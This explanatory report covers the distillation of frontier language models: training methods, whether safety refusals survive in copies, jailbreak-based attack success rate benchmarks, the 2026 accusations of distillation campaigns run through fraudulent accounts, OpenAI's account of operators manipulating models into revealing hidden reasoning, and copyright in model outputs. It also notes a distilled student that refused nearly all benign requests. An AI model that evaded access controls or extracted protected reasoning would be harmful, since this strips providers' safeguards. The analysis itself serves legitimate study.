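# Distillation of frontier models: legal protection of outputs and the loss of safety training in copies

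## What distillation copies and where safeguards sit

Distillation trains one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean named the method in 2015, when they used it to transfer most of the performance of a large neural network to a smaller one that cost less to run. It is now an ordinary part of building large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The leading labs routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Elon Musk testified at the Musk v. Altman trial that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and that AI companies generally distill one another's models, according to Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026).

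Distillation becomes contentious when a competitor distills a model without permission from its provider, the company that runs the teacher and sells access to it. In February 2026 Anthropic, the provider of Claude, accused three Chinese labs of doing this on a large scale. Such cases raise the legal question of whether a provider can stop others from training on its model's outputs. They also raise the question of whether the copy will refuse, as the original does, to help with things like bioweapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic says such copies are "unlikely to retain those safeguards". Judging that claim, or any of the legal ones, requires knowing what passes from teacher to student, which in the disputed cases is mostly text.

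### Black-box distillation, step by step

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write the next token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine these probabilities, and anyone who has the weights has the model. A paying customer of GPT-5 or Claude gets only the text the model produces. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, starts from this limit. Training another model, the student, on that text alone is called black-box distillation. Sokhansanj sees no evidence that the distillers now accused have obtained token probabilities or hidden reasoning.

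Distillation begins with choosing prompts, and the student sees the teacher's behavior only on those prompts. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to reason well, using questions from public datasets in mathematics (about 105,000 questions), programming, science and instruction following. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a general chatbot, using 200,000 prompts from a cleaned-up collection of conversations between people and chatbots. A small experiment can use far fewer examples, as in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026), where the students trained on 4,000 teacher answers.

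The distiller, whoever collects the outputs and trains the student, then sends each prompt to the teacher and stores the reply, often several replies per prompt. Many current models write a reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a task before its final answer, and a distiller who wants to copy reasoning skill values the trace at least as much as the answer. Yan and colleagues sampled their teacher, OpenAI's openly downloadable gpt-oss-120b, at two temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how far a model's output departs from its most probable tokens. The answers sampled at the higher temperature were more varied and harder for the student to fit, but they improved it more. A student trained on 50,000 of these mathematics answers scored 4.2 points higher on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, than one trained on the same number of lower-temperature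 answers.

Filtering comes next. Yan and colleagues removed answers that were too long for the student's training window, called outside software tools, lacked either a reasoning trace or a conclusion, or repeated themselves, since a student trained on repetition starts to repeat itself too. About 435,000 answers remained. Other teams filter for correctness. *Imprinting* (2026) kept only questions that every one of its teacher models had answered correctly at least once. A correctness filter also affects safety because it removes a teacher's refusals, which don't match the official answers.

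The student usually starts as a finished model with abilities of its own. The training program shows it a prompt and then the teacher's answer, one token at a time, and after each batch adjusts the weights to make the teacher's tokens slightly more probable. It scores the student only on the answer's tokens, as *SODA* describes. Yan and colleagues ran through their main data six times in each of two stages, then added a short final round in which the teacher corrected the student's own unfinished solutions. Their student, a Qwen model with four billion weights, rose from 47.4 to 83.3 percent on the 2025 AIME. However, they selected answers partly by comparing the teacher's probabilities with the student's, which a distiller of a closed model could not do. Chi and colleagues had only text from GPT-5-Chat, and plain imitation gave them a much smaller gain. Their largest student rose from 50.0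 to 50.6 on a test that GPT-4o graded, but the teacher itself scored 51.7, so there was little room to improve.

Text also carries things the distiller may not want. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) separates a teacher's decisions from its writing style, and a student trained on the teacher's writing learns both. Similarly, Chi and colleagues found that a student that only imitated GPT-5-Chat shared more of its exact word sequences than a student they had trained by a different method, but got lower grades.

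### Using the teacher's probabilities or its judgment

A developer who runs the teacher can improve on copying its text by using logit distillation, in which the student also trains on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token (logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities). A written answer shows only the token chosen at each position, while the probabilities also show how likely the teacher was to choose each alternative. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* explains that the method requires the teacher's full distribution at every position and a tokenizer, the scheme that cuts text into tokens, that both models share. Providers of closed models usually offer neither, so logit distillation is mostly limited to developers working within their own model families and researchers using models whose weights are public.

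The teacher can also score the student's work. In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more probable. Anthropic alleges that one of the three labs, DeepSeek, had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) distinguishes this method from imitation because the feedback, though it comes from the teacher's text, applies to answers that the current student has just produced. If the teacher only grades, the student need not train on any of the teacher's text, which matters somewhat to anyone trying to show that a student copied protected text.

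Chi and colleagues got this kind of feedback without having the teacher grade answers. They trained a second model, a discriminator, to tell GPT-5-Chat's answers from the student's, and rewarded the student for answers that the discriminator scored highly. They kept retraining the discriminator as the student improved. The same student model scored 50.6 after plain imitation and 52.1 with this method, slightly above its teacher.

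### The training loss

Training needs a number, the loss, that measures how far the student is from where it should be. The algorithm then changes the weights to bring that number down. For distillation with probabilities, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, use a standard form:

loss = (1 − a) × cross-entropy + a × KL(teacher ‖ student)

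Cross-entropy depends only on the probability q that the student gives to the token at this position in a reference answer. It equals −ln q, where ln is the natural logarithm, so it is zero when q is 1 and grows without limit as q approaches zero. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares the teacher's and student's probabilities across the whole vocabulary. It is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all tokens, where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. It is zero only when the two distributions agree on every token. The weight a lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much each part counts. Budathoki and colleagues chose 0.5. The program computes the loss at every position of every answer and combines the results.

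A black-box distiller doesn't have the p that the second part requires. Yan and colleagues show why training on the teacher's text still amounts to distillation. They start with the KL divergence between teacher and student over complete answers rather than single tokens. One term depends only on the teacher, so training can ignore it. The other is the average of −ln q over all the answers the teacher might give, where q is now the student's probability for the whole answer. The distiller can't sum over every possible answer, so it uses one the teacher gave. This leaves cross-entropy on the teacher's text, which is the formula above with a = 0 and the teacher's reply as the reference answer.

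Take a harmful request, and suppose for simplicity that a reply can open with only two tokens. The teacher opens with "Sorry" with probability 0.98 and with "Sure" with probability 0.02. The student, which has had some safety training but less of it, is at 0.6 and 0.4. Then:

- KL divergence = 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.6) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.4) ≈ 0.48 − 0.06 = 0.42
- Cross-entropy on "Sorry" = −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51
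- Loss with a = 0.5: about 0.47

Both parts of the loss push the student toward "Sorry", but cross-entropy keeps pushing its probability toward 1, while the KL divergence is lowest at the teacher's probability of 0.98. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, prove that with this version of the divergence, the push on the student's scores disappears only once student and teacher match. Swapping the two models in the formula gives the reverse KL divergence (0.90 in this example), and its push can fade while student and teacher are still far apart. A student that almost never opens with "Sorry" would then be slow to learn to do so.

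A black-box distiller, who sees only the teacher's text, can train the student to the same 0.98 probability of opening with "Sorry", but needs more samples. If the teacher answers this request many times, about 98 replies in 100 open with "Sorry", each with a loss of 0.51 for the student, and two open with "Sure", each with a loss of 0.92. The average loss is 0.52. This exceeds the KL divergence by about 0.10, a constant that depends only on the teacher, so with enough replies, minimizing the average loss also minimizes the divergence.

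One token can have this much effect because the start of a reply often determines the rest. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examines a Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1. For some prompts, the first sentence of the model's reasoning trace determined whether it refused or complied.

All of this assumes that the training set includes the harmful request. The loss is a sum over the prompts the distiller chose. If those prompts are all about integrals and sorting algorithms, the sum does not include the position where the teacher puts 0.98 on "Sorry" and the student puts 0.6, so the 0.42 is never added. Training then does not teach the refusal directly, and if the student's 0.6 falls to 0.5 as the weights adjust to the mathematics, the loss does not reflect the drop. Real training sets often lack harmful requests. The one behind *Imprinting* starts from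 16,364 science and mathematics questions and contains no harmful requests or refusals. None of the four subject areas that Yan and colleagues drew on is about safety. A collection of real conversations, such as the one Chi and colleagues used, is harder to classify, since real users sometimes ask for harmful things.

The student may still refuse some requests, because it may keep refusals from its own earlier training or pick up some of the teacher's caution indirectly from harmless text. Only experiments can settle how much. The form of the loss function also matters, and can make the student refuse more often. In one safety experiment by Strauss and colleagues, a version of distillation that scores each of the student's answers as a whole made a small Qwen student refuse nearly all the benign requests in a test set, compared with 17.5 percent for its teacher.

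### Safeguards in the weights and around the model

A language model trained only on internet text will continue almost any text, including a recipe for a poison. Developers therefore add safety training, which makes the model decline harmful requests and otherwise behave as they intend. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) names the two common techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training shifts the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization uses no reward model and instead raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the other. With either technique, the model learns to refuse harmful requests if the preferred answers to them are refusals.

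For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe-completions", a form of training that teaches the model to give as much help as it safely can instead of either answering fully or refusing. OpenAI found that this improved both safety and helpfulness over refusal-based training, and that it worked especially well for dual-use questions, which have both innocent and dangerous applications. This complicates the picture above for a distiller's student, because a safe completion need not open with "Sorry". The caution lies in what the answer leaves out over hundreds of tokens, so a student would have to see many such answers to learn what to omit.

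The effects of safety training are stored in a model's weights, mixed in with its other capabilities. They appear in its outputs whenever a prompt elicits them, so a student model can in principle learn them from those outputs.

Other safeguards sit outside the model. *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (Wei and Shu, 2026) lists filtering, control over who may use the interface, and logging. A filter is typically a separate program that reads the request or the draft reply and blocks it. Account checks establish who the customer is. Monitoring looks for patterns across many requests that may each look innocent, and lets the provider close the account. These safeguards run on the provider's servers, so training on the model's outputs does not copy them. The student has only the filters and checks its new operator installs, and if that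 operator publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model with none.

Anthropic's statement that copies are unlikely to retain safeguards is therefore more certain for some safeguards than for others. It is true by construction for filters, account checks and monitoring, because they sit outside the model's weights. For trained refusals it is a prediction that depends on the prompts, how the training data is filtered and what safety training the student already had. Wei and Shu write that "capability is more portable than control", but their paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. Their claim is best read as a hypothesis about safeguards trained into the weights and as a fact about those outside them.

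### Attack success rate

To test whether trained refusals survived, researchers mostly use the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. The requests come from public benchmarks, and testers may send them unchanged or wrap them in a jailbreak, wording meant to get around refusals.

Research teams rarely have people score thousands of replies, so they use a language model as an automated judge, usually one trained to sort replies into harmful and harmless. Budathoki and colleagues used Meta's Llama Guard for the AdvBench and JailbreakBench benchmarks. For SORRY-Bench and HarmBench, they used the judges supplied with those benchmarks, which are modified versions of Mistral and Llama 2 respectively.

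Attack success rates vary widely between benchmarks. Before any distillation, Budathoki and colleagues ran the same small Llama model through all four benchmarks and got 3 percent on AdvBench, 7 on JailbreakBench, 12 on HarmBench and 27 on SORRY-Bench. The HarmBench figure rose from 12 to 35 percent when they left out the chat template, the special markers that mark where the user's turn begins and ends. An attack success rate therefore means very little without the benchmark, the judge and the format used to measure it.

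Budathoki and colleagues concede that automated judges may miss some kinds of harm, but argue that comparisons within a benchmark stay consistent because the judge is the same throughout. That is mostly right, but it assumes that the judge errs equally on both models, which may not hold because a distilled student often writes in a new style. A broken model can also look safe because incoherent answers don't help an attacker, so the attack success rate needs to be reported with a measure of ordinary competence. In one of their side experiments, tampering with a Llama model's internal signal for refusal could make its output incoherent, and they warn against reading the resulting lower attack success rate as a gain in safety.

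Providers tend to report the share of jailbreak attempts that fail, rather than the attack success rate. In the jailbreak tests in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI inserts a known jailbreak into requests from its refusal tests, uses automated graders to check the replies against its content policies, and reports the share that is "not unsafe". A score of 0.95 there corresponds to an attack success rate of 5 percent. A test through a provider's public service can measure the weights and the filters together, while a test on a downloaded student model measures only the weights. Comparing the two can therefore overstate how much safety training was lost in distillation.

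## Establishing that a model was distilled

An accusation of unauthorized distillation combines three claims: someone collected the teacher's outputs, that person acted for the accused company, and the company trained its student on those outputs. The provider can observe the collection, which happens on its own servers, but has to infer who was responsible. It almost never sees the training, which happens on the distiller's computers, and the public evidence of training in the 2026 cases is thin.

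### The allegations of 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China and says the labs gained access through resellers that run large networks of accounts. Much of the traffic concerned agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

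| Accused lab | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | How Anthropic identified the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading against rubrics, censorship-safe versions of political queries | request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agents' reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
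| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, tool use | metadata, infrastructure indicators, timing against its product roadmap |

In June Anthropic accused Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, of running a distillation campaign from April 22 to June 5. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic called it the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's figures were 28.8 million interactions and 25,000 accounts. The US think tank SCSP, in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, puts the total across the February and June disclosures at 44.8 million interactions or more. It cautions that these are a provider's own allegations, which nobody has independently verified.

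Other providers made accusations too. Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways to bypass its access restrictions and harvest outputs, Just Security reports. On September 30, OpenAI described another campaign, this time aimed at its models' hidden reasoning, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*.

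The US government also made this accusation. CNAS (2026), another think tank, quotes a White House memorandum of April 23 that blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China" for deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns. On September 8, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

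The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February allegations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and Moonshot did not answer a later request for comment from CyberScoop. SCSP mentions a denial from Alibaba, but that denial concerns a separate allegation about the supply of chips. Silence is weak evidence either way, since a company that fears a lawsuit has reason to keep quiet whether or not the allegations are true.

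In May, Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai published a commentary disputing the accusations. The commentary calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique that US labs were using to accuse China of theft. Anthropic and the US agencies also call distillation legitimate in general, but they object to the fraudulent accounts and the evasion of access rules.

### Account and payment records

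Account records are the best evidence a provider has of who collected its outputs. They include network addresses, payment details and request metadata, the technical information that accompanies each prompt. Many unrelated people can share a network address, so a single match is weak evidence, but several matches together are much less likely to be a coincidence. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic reports shared payment methods, identical traffic patterns and coordinated timing across accounts, and metadata that pointed to individual researchers. It says it identified all three labs "with high confidence", in some cases with help from other companies that had seen the same actors on their platforms.

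Anthropic published descriptions of this evidence but not the records themselves, so outsiders can't tell how many accounts the metadata tied to a lab.

Even knowing exactly who used a model would not establish why, because employees of AI companies also use rival models for ordinary work. The NSA, CISA and FBI themselves write that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for internal software development. Such use could break Anthropic's rules without any of the output entering a training set. The same is true when a lab benchmarks a rival's model against its own.

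Resellers also make distillation harder to identify. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. SCSP warns that a reseller's presence does not prove that all its customers are distilling. The figure of 16 million exchanges therefore depends on how Anthropic separated distillation from other traffic, which its announcement doesn't explain.

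### Traffic patterns

The prompts are better evidence of purpose than the accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt requesting that Claude act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business might send that prompt once, but Anthropic says it saw variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability.

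Some requests make little sense except as a way to produce training data. DeepSeek's prompts allegedly asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response and write it out step by step. A developer training a reasoning model needs a great deal of this text, which is rarely useful to a customer who already has the answer. The grading that DeepSeek allegedly had Claude do is more ambiguous, because a company only evaluating its own chatbot would send similar requests. A university team gathering answers for an experiment could also produce repetitive traffic.

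The volume of traffic is weaker evidence of distillation than it looks. Alibaba allegedly ran 28.8 million interactions through 25,000 accounts over 45 days. Piyush Sharma, who runs the security company Tuskira, told CyberScoop that with that many interactions, "the goal was clearly replication". But the total comes to about 26 per account per day, which a working programmer could easily reach. Coordination between the accounts makes the traffic suspicious, so the case depends on how well Anthropic established that coordination.

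A low count doesn't rule out distillation either. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are about 1 percent of MiniMax's, but Yan and colleagues greatly improved a small model's mathematics with only about three times as many teacher answers as DeepSeek's alleged count. The effect of 150,000 exchanges on a model as large as DeepSeek's is unknown, and in some of them the teacher may have been grading rather than writing text for the student to imitate.

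The OpenAI case shows how much traffic evidence can reveal when the target is unusual. OpenAI's reasoning models write a reasoning trace that customers don't see in full. According to OpenAI, the operators manipulated the models into reproducing this protected text visibly, without breaking its encryption or getting into a database. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports low-level activity from July 1, then 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and 15,000 suspicious users by July 28, when OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the campaign.

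The July 24 and 25 figures average four prompts per user, so no limit on individual use would have flagged these users. The evidence is the content of their requests, since an ordinary customer has no reason to make a model transcribe its protected reasoning. Sokhansanj saw no evidence that the accused distillers had obtained hidden reasoning. If OpenAI's account is right, it is the first such evidence.

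OpenAI's evidence about who was responsible is much weaker. OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but says it is unclear whether all the activity was related. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more "for security reasons". Outside researchers reported a similar vulnerability to OpenAI in August, so people other than Moonshot's alleged agents could find it. OpenAI describes the activity only as "consistent with adversarial distillation". Its account establishes an attempt to extract reasoning, but the link to any particular student model remains an inference.

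### Timing

Providers also compare the dates of suspicious traffic with those of product releases. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that the campaign's timing fit MiniMax's public roadmap. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

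This fits distillation, since a distiller wants the best teacher available, but it also fits a software team that wants the best programming assistant. AI companies release models so often that heavy traffic at almost any time will precede some launch. Timing is more useful for ruling claims out, because a student can't have trained on a teacher that did not yet exist.

Part of the joint advisory fails that simple test. The NSA, CISA and FBI list twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. The agencies date R1 to early 2025, and DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. Neither could have contributed to the original R1 or V3, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out well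 after the period the agencies give.

Of the twelve models on the list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the model that the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini" were available when R1 appeared. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, the Gemini 2.5 previews and Grok 4 followed.

Two charitable readings would explain the advisory's list, but the advisory supports neither, and both conflict with its own dates. The agencies may have used "R1 and V3" loosely for everything DeepSeek built in 2025, since DeepSeek updated both models during the year and was still releasing new versions of V3 that autumn. They may also have listed every model that DeepSeek queried, whatever it did with the answers.

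So the advisory's account of how DeepSeek trained the original R1 can't be right as written. This matters because that model's low cost drew so much attention. The agencies say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, so only distillation before V3's release can support the criticism.

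Because of this error, each entry in the advisory's lists of models needs to be checked, and the agencies' authority can't replace the underlying evidence. The advisory and Anthropic's announcements also can't safely be treated as independent confirmation of each other, since the agencies may have relied partly on what the providers told them. The error doesn't clear DeepSeek, because R1 could have learned from GPT-4o or an earlier model, and OpenAI's complaint to Congress doesn't depend on the advisory's list. It also doesn't refute the agencies' allegations about the other five companies, such as the claim that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

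### Evidence from the student

A student model's answers can be evidence that it was distilled, and once the model is released, anyone can question it without having to trust the provider. Sometimes the student identifies itself as the teacher, as DeepSeek's V3 sometimes did when it told users it was ChatGPT.

Such evidence should count for as much as it is likelier under distillation than without it. In the usual formula:

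odds after = odds before × P(evidence | distilled) / P(evidence | not distilled)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all student models distilled from ChatGPT would call themselves ChatGPT, and so would a quarter of other student models. A model's claim to be ChatGPT would then have a likelihood ratio of 2, raising even odds that it was distilled from ChatGPT to 2 to 1, or 67 percent. If a resemblance in style also had a ratio of 2, the odds would rise to 4 to 1, or 80 percent, but only if the claim and the resemblance were independent evidence. They often aren't, because both can come from the same training text.

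The open web is the most obvious innocent source of that text. People have posted a great many chatbot conversations there since 2022, so training data taken from web pages of those years will include many in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT. Researchers also publish collections of chatbot conversations. A developer can therefore train on a provider's outputs without collecting them from the provider. The absence of the teacher's name also proves little, because a distiller can remove it from the data.

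Another innocent source is a model whose weights the provider has released. Yan and colleagues distilled OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone may download, and their student model may well have picked up traits that gpt-oss-120b shares with OpenAI's closed models. The NSA, CISA and FBI include the smaller gpt-oss-20b in their list of models that Moonshot distilled, although anyone can use it without an OpenAI account.

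Resemblance can also pass through an intermediate model. If one company distills OpenAI's models and a second company distills the resulting model, the second company's model may resemble OpenAI's models even though its developer never used them.

Measuring resemblance precisely doesn't remove these explanations, but it does show how much resemblance there is to explain. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* treats the problem as a guessing game. A tester sends prompts to a hidden model, which is equally likely to be the teacher or the student, and guesses which one replied. The score is the tester's advantage over a coin toss:

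advantage = |P(correct guess) − 1/2|

The tester's advantage is its accuracy minus 0.5, so it is 0 when the tester can't tell the models apart and 0.5 when the tester is always right. In one version of the test, a language model acting as judge saw two answers to the same prompt and tried to pick the teacher's. The experimenter, Munawar Hasan, repeated each comparison with the answers in the opposite order and kept only consistent verdicts. For a Qwen teacher and student, the advantage fell from 0.158 before distillation to 0.081 after it, which means the judge's accuracy fell from about 66 percent to about 58 percent. The remaining differences were clearest in style and formatting, on technical questions, and on prompts with altered wording.

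Hasan also measured how similar the two models' answers were in meaning, with higher scores for closer answers. Distillation raised the score from 0.788 to 0.862 for the Qwen pair and from 0.814 to 0.874 for a Llama pair. The 0.862 alone would not prove copying, because the Qwen student had scored 0.788 before it saw any of the teacher's answers. Part of that initial similarity probably comes from the teacher and student belonging to the same model family, and any two competent models will give similar answers to many questions.

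To isolate the 0.074 that distillation added, an accuser would need a copy of the student from before the alleged distillation. The accused company has one, but the accuser usually doesn't unless the student started from a public model. The accuser would also have to show that the student is closer to this teacher than to other possible teachers. Hasan's game does not test this because it involves only one teacher and one student.

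A provider could get stronger evidence by planting an unusual pattern in its replies to suspicious accounts and later looking for it in the student model. If the pattern appeared nowhere else, ordinary web text could not explain a match. The provider would still have to rule out that someone had published or resold those replies.

Benchmark scores are the weakest evidence of distillation available from the student model. Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of the accused labs depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. SCSP estimates that the gap between the best US and Chinese models on a combined index of more than 50 benchmarks shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to 9 by November 2025. It concedes that such data can't show how much of China's gains came from distillation and how much from its own engineering.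 The gap also widened during months when the US agencies say several of the companies were distilling heavily, which isn't what we would expect if distillation simply closed the gap.

### Testimony and training records

Direct proof of training has to come from the distiller. Internal messages, lists of training data and the stored data could show which outputs a company used and for which model. A court can order a company to hand over this material, but someone has to sue first. The day after its February accusation, Anthropic had announced no lawsuit against the three labs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*).

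The clearest public admission came from an American company, xAI. On April 30, 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk testified under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers that xAI had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). He first called distillation a "general practice" among AI companies and then said that xAI had "partly" done it, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk Admits xAI Used OpenAI Models for Grok Training*.

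Sworn testimony against one's own company is better evidence of training than any traffic log or measure of similarity. Musk's remark about the rest of the industry deserves less weight, because he had an interest in making xAI's conduct look normal and knew less directly what other companies do. His admission also complicates the case against others. The US agencies list Grok 4, an xAI model, among DeepSeek's sources. If Grok learned partly from OpenAI's models, a model distilled from Grok could show traces of OpenAI's text even if its developer took nothing from OpenAI. The reported testimony does not establish how likely that is, because "partly" does not specify which versions of Grok learned from OpenAI's models or how much of their training data came from them.

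## Who owns a single model output

When a black-box distiller sends Claude a coding question and stores the answer in a training set, it copies the full text. *AI distillation and the law*, an article in Monash University's magazine Monash Lens, argues that distillation "copies behaviour, not text", but that describes the aim rather than the method. If someone else holds copyright in the answer, the distiller needs permission or a legal excuse. A provider suing for infringement must therefore show that copyright in the answer exists and that the provider owns it. The result can differ between the United States, where the complaining providers are based, and China, where most of the accused labs are, because each country's copyright law generally governs only copying done there.

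### The human-authorship rule in the United States

The leading US case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, arose from a 2019 application to register a picture made by the Creativity Machine, an image generator built by the computer scientist Stephen Thaler. He named the machine as author and himself as owner. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025. Judge Millett (2025) based the decision on the Copyright Act of 1976, which doesn't define "author". Under the Act, a copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, certain rights pass to a widow or children, and a transfer of ownership needs a signature. The Act also treats machines as tools that have owners. No single provision settles the matter, since a childless author is still an author, but together they make sense only if authors are human.

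US law lets an employer be "considered the author" of what its staff create, and Thaler argued that the machine was his employee. Millett answered that this rule gives employers rights only in work that a human created. The same reasoning would prevent a provider such as OpenAI from claiming authorship of GPT-5's output by treating the model as an employee.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's case on March 2, 2026, which leaves the ruling in place. The Court could still take up human authorship in a later case, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026).

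The ruling left two questions open. Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine worked autonomously, and only later argued that he was the author because he had made and used it. The court held that he had waived that argument, so it didn't decide whether the argument was right. A provider could make only half of that argument, because it built the model and trained it to answer in a certain way, but the customer used it. The court also didn't decide whether the Constitution requires a human author, which leaves open whether Congress could extend copyright to machine-made text.

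The person who writes the prompt has a different claim. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone don't give a user enough control to be the author of the output. The Office relied partly on cases about commissioned work. Under those cases, a customer who gives an artist detailed directions but doesn't control how the artist carries them out contributes only ideas, which copyright doesn't protect.

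The Copyright Office tested Google's Gemini with a long prompt for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The picture left out some of what the prompt asked for, filled in everything it left open, and showed a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture. Language models also give varying replies to the same prompt, and distillers use this variation when they collect several replies to one prompt. On the Office's reasoning, the variation is evidence that the distiller didn't author any of the replies.

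A provider would probably fail the same test. Its staff influenced how the model answers in general, but none of them chose the words of this reply, and usually none of them saw the question. A court might find more human choice in a writing style that the staff deliberately designed, but copyright doesn't protect style as such.

Some scholars think the Office set too high a standard for authorship. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag told it that people who give a model enough detail for the output to reflect their original conception should count as authors. The Authors Guild, by contrast, compared repeated prompting to spinning a roulette wheel until a good result comes up. Jason Allen, who made a prize-winning picture with the image generator Midjourney, is litigating the question in a Colorado federal court. Allen says he used more than 600 prompts,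 and the Office refused registration three times, according to the law firm McBrayer. He was still seeking a ruling in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

A win for Allen would not help providers much, because it would give copyright to people who write elaborate prompts, and in a distillation campaign the distiller writes the prompts.

The Office does recognize copyright in human writing that remains perceptible in an output. A user who pastes in a story and asks the model to rewrite it in the third person keeps the rights in whatever remains of the original. Likewise, if a model reproduces a page of a novel, the novelist's copyright still applies, so the novelist rather than the provider could complain about the copying. A provider might own a passage if the model repeated text written by the provider's staff, such as the standing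 instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Answers to mathematics and programming questions will seldom contain such a passage.

### The United Kingdom and China

British law is more favorable to copyright in an ordinary chatbot answer. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers literary and other works that a computer generates without a human author. The legal author is whoever undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work", and protection lasts 50 years from when the work is made.

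The provider and the user both make arrangements of a kind, since the provider trains and runs the model and the user asks the question. The law firm RPC says in *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* that the author of generative AI output will usually be the person who enters the prompt. That seems the better reading for a single answer, because the provider arranged for a general service and only the user arranged for this particular text. But when the UK's Intellectual Property Office reviewed the provision in 2022, it found no case applying it to AI. The provision is also hard to reconcile with the rule that a literary work must be original, because courts usually look for originality in a human author's choices, and the works it covers by definition have no human author.

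*UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, a post on the legal blog IPKat, reports that the UK government is keeping section 9(3) under review and would prefer to remove it. The government set out this position in its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published on March 18, 2026. According to the post, removal would probably end protection for purely AI-generated works but might leave it for works that people make with AI's help. If Parliament repeals the section, providers would lose little, since on RPC's reading they usually didn't own the copyright.

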